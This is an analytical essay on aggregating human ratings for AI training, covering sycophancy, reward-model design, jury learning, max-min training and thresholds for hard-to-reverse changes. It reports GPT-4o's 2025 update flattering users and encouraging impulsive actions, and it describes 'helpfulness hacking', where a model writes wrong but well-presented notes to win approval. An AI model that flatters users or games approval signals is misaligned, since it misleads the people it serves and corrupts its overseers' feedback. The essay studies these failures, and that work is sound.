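Raters described the AI's notes as more neutral and better sourced. A fact-check should be both, so these descriptions aren't evidence that the notes were empty. An earlier experiment also found that ambiguous statements did not win broader support. The risk of empty answers is probably greater for advice and opinion, where someone may want a definite answer.

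### OpenAI's flattering model

A model rewarded for approval may learn to win it in ways that raters wouldn't endorse if they noticed. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" when the model writes notes. It could write a note that is wrong but sounds neutral and is well presented. In chatbots, the best-known form is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

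The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company had tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

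More users would not have corrected the bias, because a larger sample does not reduce an error that people share. Suppose people's liking for flattery raises an answer's approval rate by five percentage points. In a random sample of 100 people, the standard error is also about five points. With a million people, the standard error falls to about 0.05 points, but the five-point bias remains.

A diversity threshold would help against a bias only if some groups didn't share it. Requiring approval from both left and right, or from 20 countries, doesn't filter out flattery if people in all of those groups enjoy praise.

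The episode isn't a clean test of this argument, though, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish results for the thumbs-up signal alone. People who click a thumbs-up button aren't a random sample of users, and the button records whether they liked an answer at that moment, not whether it helped them. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The same users might have given better evidence if OpenAI had asked them a week later whether the advice was any good.

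User feedback also helped expose the problem, because it was one of the signals OpenAI monitored during the two days after the release. Feedback from many users can therefore help a company find a fault that such feedback helped create, if the company collects more than signs of approval.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best solution changes the probability of each answer as follows:

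new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry score difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. If the starting model writes the agreeable answer half the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by e², about 7.4, so the model then writes it 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses in more detail how a bias in the labels can produce a reward for agreement over correctness.

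An agreement threshold would remove some of the bias toward flattery. A pair of answers that differ only in flattery would get 55% agreement and fail a 70% threshold, if enough people rated it. But flattery could still push an answer with other advantages over the threshold, because the same 0.2 increase in log-odds would raise a 68% preference to 72%.

How strongly people prefer agreeable answers depends on the dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how much each answer validated the user's claims. They then took the share of comparisons where people chose the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share where people chose the less agreeable one.

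| Dataset | Who rated | Chose more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chose less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Agreeing with users is often right, because they may be correct, but it is more worrying when they are wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose raters slightly preferred answers that pushed back.

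The dataset designed to cover diverse values had the smallest bias, which is encouraging for people who want broader panels of raters. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so we can't attribute the smaller bias to having raters from five countries. Chatbot Arena shows that a large, open pool of raters isn't enough to prevent the bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree in general. A breadth threshold could make this more likely. People with different views probably approve of the same answer more often when the user is obviously right, so discarding contested pairs might remove many of the cases where the model should have learned to object.

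Training a separate model for each person or group would preserve their differences, but it can also encourage sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that collecting many views is therefore not enough. A model may represent the public's disagreements well on average and still tell each user that they are right.

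### Recording the split

Developers can avoid some of these distortions by replacing the pass mark, which turns every set of ratings into a yes or a no. One option is to train the reward model to predict how people would divide. If s is the observed share who prefer X and p is the predicted share, training minimises:

loss = −[s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p equals s, so the model learns to predict 74% on the contested pairs in the opening example. If the developer replaced the votes with the label "X is better", s would be 1 and training would push the prediction towards 100%.

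A prediction of 74% could still mean either that everyone is slightly unsure or that two groups are firmly opposed. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, the standard reward model fits one score to each answer, so it can't represent the difference. A distributional reward model instead predicts the range of scores different people would give.

For example, suppose 80% of people would score one answer at +1 and 20% would score it at −2, while everyone would score a second answer at 0.3. The first answer has the higher average, 0.4, but a cautious developer could compare the tenth-percentile scores, which are −2 and 0.3, and choose the second.

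Predicting a distribution can also prevent exaggerated agreement. If ten raters each have a 60% chance of finding a note helpful, a program that assigns each rater their most likely answer will predict ten helpful ratings. The *Supernotes* program instead draws each answer at random according to its probability, which gives six helpful ratings on average. De and colleagues found that this brought the predicted scores significantly closer to the real ones.

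In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell tested distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer, on data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Using the lower end of each range made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

The method needs enough ratings per item, or enough similar items, to learn how people's judgments divide. The developer must still decide which answer the chatbot gives, because it can't give an answer that is 74% X. If the developer chooses the answer with the highest average score, group B loses as before.

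### Choosing a jury

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022. In this method, a model predicts how each rater would judge an item. The developer decides who should sit on the jury, such as six people from each group. The program draws raters who match that description and combines their predicted judgments. It can repeat this with many juries to reduce the effect of chance.

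On the contested pairs, a jury that reflects the pool of raters would prefer X by 74% on average, while a jury with equal numbers from A and B would split evenly. The method therefore requires the developer to state openly how much each group should count. In an ordinary dataset, that depends on who happened to sign up. When Gordon and colleagues let practitioners design their own juries, the juries changed 14% of the classifications.

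In *Supernotes*, a predicted jury identified the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, nearly twice the rate of random guessing. Accuracy fell to 49% for posts with more than three notes. The shortfall from 0.40 to 0.32 also suggests that a model writing for a predicted jury can exploit the jury's errors without producing notes that real people rate more highly.

Errors are likely to be largest for people who supplied little training data, and they may include the minorities the jury is supposed to represent. A developer could put six simulated members of group B on every jury and still misrepresent the group, so real people from group B would have to check a sample of the verdicts.

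### Training for the worst-off group

Max-min training estimates a separate reward for each group and trains the model to raise the lowest one:

choose the model that maximises the smallest of r_A, r_B, …

Here r_A is the average reward that group A's reward model gives the language model's answers. Consider three possible answers to a contested question, scored from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Average, weighted 80–20 | Lowest |
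|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Compromise | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours X, while max-min training favours the compromise. Unlike a 60% threshold in each group, max-min training still lets the model learn from the contested pair. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that their version of the method raised minority groups' win rates (the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats another's) by more than 33% without making the majority's results worse.

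Max-min training can also make one group much worse off to help another slightly. If a fourth answer scored 9 with group A and 5 with group B, and a fifth scored 5.1 with both, it would pick the fifth. Group A would lose 3.9 points for group B to gain 0.1. The p-mean, the adjustable average that Blair and colleagues use for bridging, would avoid such an extreme choice.

The groups' scores are also hard to compare. An early version of the Habermas Machine tried both an equal-weight average and a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Tessler and colleagues explain that such rules assume one person's strength of feeling can be measured against another's. They may also reward exaggeration, because someone who gives every answer except their favourite a score of zero becomes the person the model must satisfy. Rankings prevent this kind of exaggeration, which is one reason to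 prefer the simulated election, but a ranking doesn't record whether a person finds their second choice almost as good as their first or intolerable.

### Estimating the views of small groups

Any rule that gives weight to each group can go wrong when a group has only a few raters. Statistical shrinkage reduces this problem by combining the group's result with the overall result:

estimate = (n × group's share + k × overall share) / (n + k)

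Here n is the number of raters in the group, and k sets how much weight the overall result gets. A standard choice for k is the variance of a single vote divided by the variance of the groups' true shares. If 74% of people prefer X overall, and groups' true shares typically differ from that by about 14 percentage points, k is about 10.

| Raters in group | Group's share for X | Estimate with k = 10 |
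|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 60% |
| 20 | 25% | 41% |
| 100 | 25% | 29% |

With four raters, one person's vote moves the raw share by 25 points but the estimate by only about seven, so a few unusual raters are less likely to block a label.

The drawback is that the estimate makes a small group with different views look more like everyone else than it is. If none of four raters in group B prefers X, the estimate for the group is still 53%. As in a deliberative poll, the developer would have to recruit more of the group's members to learn what they think. The estimate also depends on which other raters the group is compared with. Indigenous raters in Canada may have views closer to those of Indigenous raters in Australia than to those of other raters in Canada.

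Community Notes shrinks each note's score towards zero instead of towards a group average. Li and Bakker saw the effect in their experiment, where the AI's notes usually arrived later than human notes and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51. Only 13.1% of the AI's notes became Helpful, against 18.0% of the human notes. But when the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher, 0.21 against 0.18. In training data, shrinking scores towards zero would make items with few ratings look low in quality.

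### Asking for more when a change is hard to undo

A developer doesn't need the same level of support for every decision. If p is the probability that a change is good, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss when:

p > harm if wrong / (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

If the possible harm and benefit are equal, a probability above 50% is enough. If the harm is four times as large as the benefit, the probability must exceed 80%, and at 19 times, it must exceed 95%. Changes that are hard to reverse usually do more harm when they are wrong, because the harm lasts longer.

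This probability is different from the share of people who approve. If 90% of users like a flattering model, that doesn't make it 90% likely to be good for them. A developer has to consider approval together with other evidence, such as expert tests. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user tests looked good. That could let a few testers overrule many satisfied users, which seems right when the users may share a bias.

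X already applies different standards to different changes. Its rule for notes on images and videos is strict because a mistake could spread far. For Collaborative Notes, the system readily replaces a Not Helpful draft but sets a very high threshold for revising a Helpful one, unless the Helpful draft proves inaccurate. De and colleagues describe this rule but don't test whether the threshold is set at the right level.

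Some decisions in AI training are much harder to reverse than others. OpenAI reduced much of GPT-4o's flattery by changing its written instructions, then took about 24 hours to restore the old model. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. It would make sense to require much broader support for publishing weights than for changing an instruction.

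A high threshold for change also keeps existing behaviour in place, including bad behaviour. If OpenAI had needed broad agreement for any change to ChatGPT, the rule might have delayed the update that made it overly flattering, but it could equally have delayed the update's removal. Developers can reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for returning to an earlier version they have already tested.
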